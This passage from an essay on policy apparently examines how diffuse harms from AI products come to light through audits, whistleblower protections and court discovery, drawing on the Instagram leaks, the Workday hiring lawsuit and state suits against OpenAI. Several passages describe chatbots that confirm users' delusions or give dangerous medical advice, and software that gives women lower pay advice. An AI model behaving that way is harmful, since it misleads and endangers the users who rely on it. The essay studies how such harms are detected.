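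A stronger version would let a regulator choose the researchers and the questions, and require every large provider to answer them. The regulator could also add artificial conversations with known faults to the data and check whether the provider's search found them. That would test both the provider's competence and its honesty without anyone reading a real user's messages. This version would be slow. Anthropic describes its pilot as slow and resource-intensive, even though it involved only three partners and the company already had the tool, the data and a reason to cooperate.

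### Use that no provider can search

These methods don't work when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no company receives the conversations. Every study described here would miss a harm that drove people away from the large providers, or that mainly affected people who had already left. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers could in principle search conversations themselves, but Stein and colleagues note that those customers often expect privacy.

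Researchers can partly make up for this by auditing a downloaded copy, but they would still need a survey to estimate how many people ask the model about pay.

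## Whistleblower channels and court disclosure

When a provider finds that its product harms people, it may keep the finding to itself. An employee can then disclose it, or a court can order the company to hand it over. The case for relying on employees goes like this:

1. AI providers hold data that reveal diffuse harms.
2. Some of their staff see what the data reveal.
3. The company may decide not to publish it.
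4. Staff will disclose it if the law protects them from retaliation.
5. So protecting staff will bring diffuse harms to light.

Step 3 is hardly in dispute, but the others are weaker than they look.

### Data that nobody has analysed

Step 1 is true of raw data, since a provider's logs contain every salary its assistant has suggested. But until someone compares the averages for men and women, staff know no more about any gap than users do and have nothing to disclose. An engineer could run the comparison unasked, but the privacy rules that stop staff from browsing conversations would make this harder.

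Companies have a reason not to run the comparison, because the result could leak or come out in a lawsuit. Protecting whistleblowers helps only with findings that already exist, and it might slightly reduce the number of findings.

### What Instagram's researchers measured

In the best-known disclosure of this kind, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen revealed a large collection of internal documents in September 2021. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Harvard case study, calls them "The Facebook Papers". Some of them described three years of research that the company had chosen to do on how Instagram affected young people. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

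Facebook, now Meta, replied through its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. The researchers had asked people aged 13 and over whether they had experienced each of 12 problems and, if so, whether Instagram made it better, made it worse, or had no effect. Raychoudhury gave these results for teenage girls.

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
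|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | About 32% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The "one in three" was therefore a share of girls who already had body image problems, not of all girls. Body image was the only one of the 12 problems for which more girls said Instagram had made things worse than said it had made them better. Another slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, but that finding came from focus groups of 40 teenagers chosen because they were struggling.

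A separate survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers found that, among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury answered that this was only about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 teenagers. Both figures can be right if about one in ten of those surveyed had suicidal thoughts. Even 1% would be many people on a service of Instagram's size.

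Meta was right about the denominators, and right that the research "did not measure causal relationships". But the second point applies equally to Meta's own defence. Girls can't compare their mood with what it would have been without Instagram, so one girl's belief that it helped is no better as evidence than another's belief that it hurt.

Surveys like these don't depend on people complaining, which removes one obstacle to detecting diffuse harm. But a girl whose view of her body had slowly worsened, and who never suspected Instagram, would have ticked "no effect". The leaked figures could be too high or too low, and the documents don't contain enough information to tell which.

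The leak prompted Meta to release the two main slide decks with its own notes on every slide, and the documents later became evidence in many lawsuits, according to Context's *How leaked Facebook documents propelled social media lawsuits*.

### Fewer people may see the next study

One of those lawsuits produced stronger evidence than Haugen had. In November 2025, Reuters reported on filings by American school districts that described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study that the public had not known about. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Unlike the Instagram surveys, this study measured what happened when people went without the product. The school districts allege that Meta buried the result. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, since people who give up Facebook know they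 have done so and may expect to feel better.

Haugen's disclosure may also have made later ones harder. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. According to the documents, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics about six weeks after her leak. Researchers could involve lawyers so that their work would be legally privileged, or describe their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research, but if the employees' account is right, Haugen's disclosure made steps 1 and 2 less likely to hold in later cases.

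The number of people who see a finding matters a great deal. Suppose each employee who sees it has a 1% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^*n*

where *n* is the number who see it. That makes 87% for 200 people, 18% for 20 and 5% for 5. Facebook's researchers had posted their 2020 slides on an internal message board. A company that sends such slides only to its lawyers and a few executives can prevent most leaks without threatening anybody.

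Disclosures from inside AI companies have mostly concerned policies and decisions. In August 2025, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage. The guidelines mattered because they applied to every child who used the chatbots. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that a departing economist had complained of pressure to produce advocacy. OpenAI disputed this. Neither disclosure included a measured rate of harm.

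### The price of speaking up

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts and the risks that concerned the employees weren't illegal.

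In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety and a planned product. The company said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and had nothing to do with her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that employees still at the company will form their own views about why she was dismissed.

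### What current law protects

Most diffuse harms fit badly into whistleblower law, because they may break no law and cause no catastrophe.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | Lower pay advice | A chatbot that confirms delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Only if they reasonably think it illegal | Only if they reasonably think it illegal |
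| California's SB 53 | Mainly staff who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks | No | Almost certainly not |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers | Breaches of the Act | Arguable | Arguable |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Violations of federal law, and dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Probably not | Plausibly |

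SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The $6 billion pay loss is big enough but meets none of the other criteria. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. An employee might not be able to report that danger as a catastrophic risk.

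All employees can report breaches of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer's false statement about catastrophic risk, but not one about bias in pay advice. The law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The maximum state penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, and an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention journalists. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, and LawAI notes that it covers contractors and serious dangers to even one person. It may therefore better suit a harm to health that breaks no rule.

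The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in late November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). People with a professional connection to a provider can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations", and the word "other" suggests that a harmful practice counts only if it violates the Act. At first, people who used the channel had no legal protection if they broke a confidentiality agreement. The Whistleblower Directive has covered them since 2 August 2026, according to a Commission statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

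The directive's definition of a breach may cover some lawful harms, because it includes acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules as well as acts that are strictly unlawful. One purpose of the AI Act is to protect fundamental rights, so an employee could argue that giving women systematically lower pay advice defeats that purpose. The argument is reasonable, but an employee who relied on it would be risking their career.

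The AI Office also takes complaints from the public. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, anyone with grounds to think a company has infringed the Act can complain, though not anonymously. The figure $58,800 alone does not give a woman who reads it such grounds.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, would go furthest. Senators offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that August. The bill would protect someone who reported a failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the company had broken no law. Contracts couldn't waive this protection, and an employee who lost their job for reporting could get it back with double the lost pay.

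A chatbot that regularly confirmed users' delusions would probably meet that test, although a company might argue that a risk of 1 in 1,300 conversations isn't "specific". Lower pay and shifted opinions are not obviously dangers to health or safety. The bill's definition of an "artificial system" also excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. Other parts of its definition of AI might still cover a slanted autocomplete, which could influence people without their noticing, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

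Haugen found another way to report a harm that was itself lawful, by complaining to the US securities regulator that Facebook had misled investors about what its research showed. Staff at an AI company might be able to make the same kind of complaint if the company publicly called its pay advice unbiased while holding a study that showed a gap. They would have much less to report if the company had made no such claim.

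Even perfect protection wouldn't make step 4 true, because people also stay silent out of loyalty or because they don't think a problem is serious enough. Someone might risk a career over evidence that a product harms children, but probably not over a 2% difference between two columns in a spreadsheet.

### What a court can compel

A lawsuit can bring out evidence even if no employee comes forward. During discovery, a stage of an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. But someone has to suspect a harm and sue first.

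Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and every one rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, which suggested that no person had read the applications (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), relaying Reuters). He sued Workday in February 2023. He might never have suspected the software if the employers had waited a week to reject him.

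His own record proves little. According to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.04%

or about 1 in 2,700. That looks damning until one remembers that applicants' chances differ enormously and that millions of people apply. Plenty of them will have long runs of rejections without any discrimination. To show that the software treats groups differently, the plaintiffs need data on many applicants, and they have had mixed success in getting them.

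| What the plaintiffs sought | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| A list of customers using certain AI features | Workday had to provide it (July 2025) |
| Workday's own tests for bias | Workday could withhold them (May 2026) |
| Its customers' data on applicants | Workday did not have to produce them (May 2026) |
| Records about Workday's own workforce | Workday had to provide them (May 2026) |

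Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) describes the first decision, and *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the rest. The ruling on bias tests matters most for diffuse harm, because those tests could show directly whether the software treats groups differently. The court held that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies organise their testing this way. A company can therefore measure a harm, tell the public that it tests for bias, and keep the results from the people who may have been harmed.

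Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the applicant data, but the court found that Workday had no legal right to demand it from its customers. Evidence is similarly split between companies when one builds a product on another's general-purpose model.

In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs' claims under California law to go ahead because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools there. The ruling, described in Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, considered only whether the allegations were adequate and did not decide whether they were true. In 2025 Lin had provisionally let older applicants join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 did. The plaintiffs did not ask for wider class certification until September 2026.

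Workday opposed that request in November and asked Lin to break up the existing group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Almost four years after Mobley sued, the court has not yet seen a comparison of how the software treats older and younger applicants.

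Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, since people joined the case because employers had turned them down, and their stories would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger ones was wider at the 112 employers than at the others. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

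Discovery also depends on how hard the lawyers work. According to a court order published by Justia, the plaintiffs had issued no third-party subpoenas despite having received the customer list in October 2025. Their lawyers appeared not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents for months. Gao and colleagues needed no plaintiff or subpoena to audit fourteen models, but they couldn't test the software that employers actually use.

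State governments are in a better position to sue than a rejected applicant. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. A state can generally challenge a misleading claim to consumers without identifying each person it harmed, and can demand records before it sues. These suits could therefore reveal company data on how often such conversations occur. However, they began with harms that families and journalists had already noticed, and an attorney general who doesn't suspect a harm has no reason to request the records that would reveal it.

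### One disclosure for every user

A single internal study can cover more people than any outside audit. If an employee disclosed a comparison of all the salaries an assistant had suggested to women and men in a year, the public would have evidence covering 5 million women, drawn from real requests whose total number was known. The disclosure would take almost no resources, though it could harm the employee.

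But regulators cannot control when a leak happens or what it contains. Haugen took documents that existed in 2021, and she could not repeat the survey to find out whether Instagram had improved by 2023. By the time a court releases a study of an AI model, the provider may have replaced that model several times.

Employees are more likely to leak shocking findings than dull ones, and journalists are more likely to publish them, so leaks are a biased sample of what companies know and can't show how common a type of harm is.

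The absence of a leak is weak evidence too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a harmful finding, and that 20 employees would have seen it, which gives the 18% chance of disclosure calculated above. If nothing leaks, the probability that the company is hiding something becomes

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 45%

so silence from the staff has lowered it by only about five percentage points.
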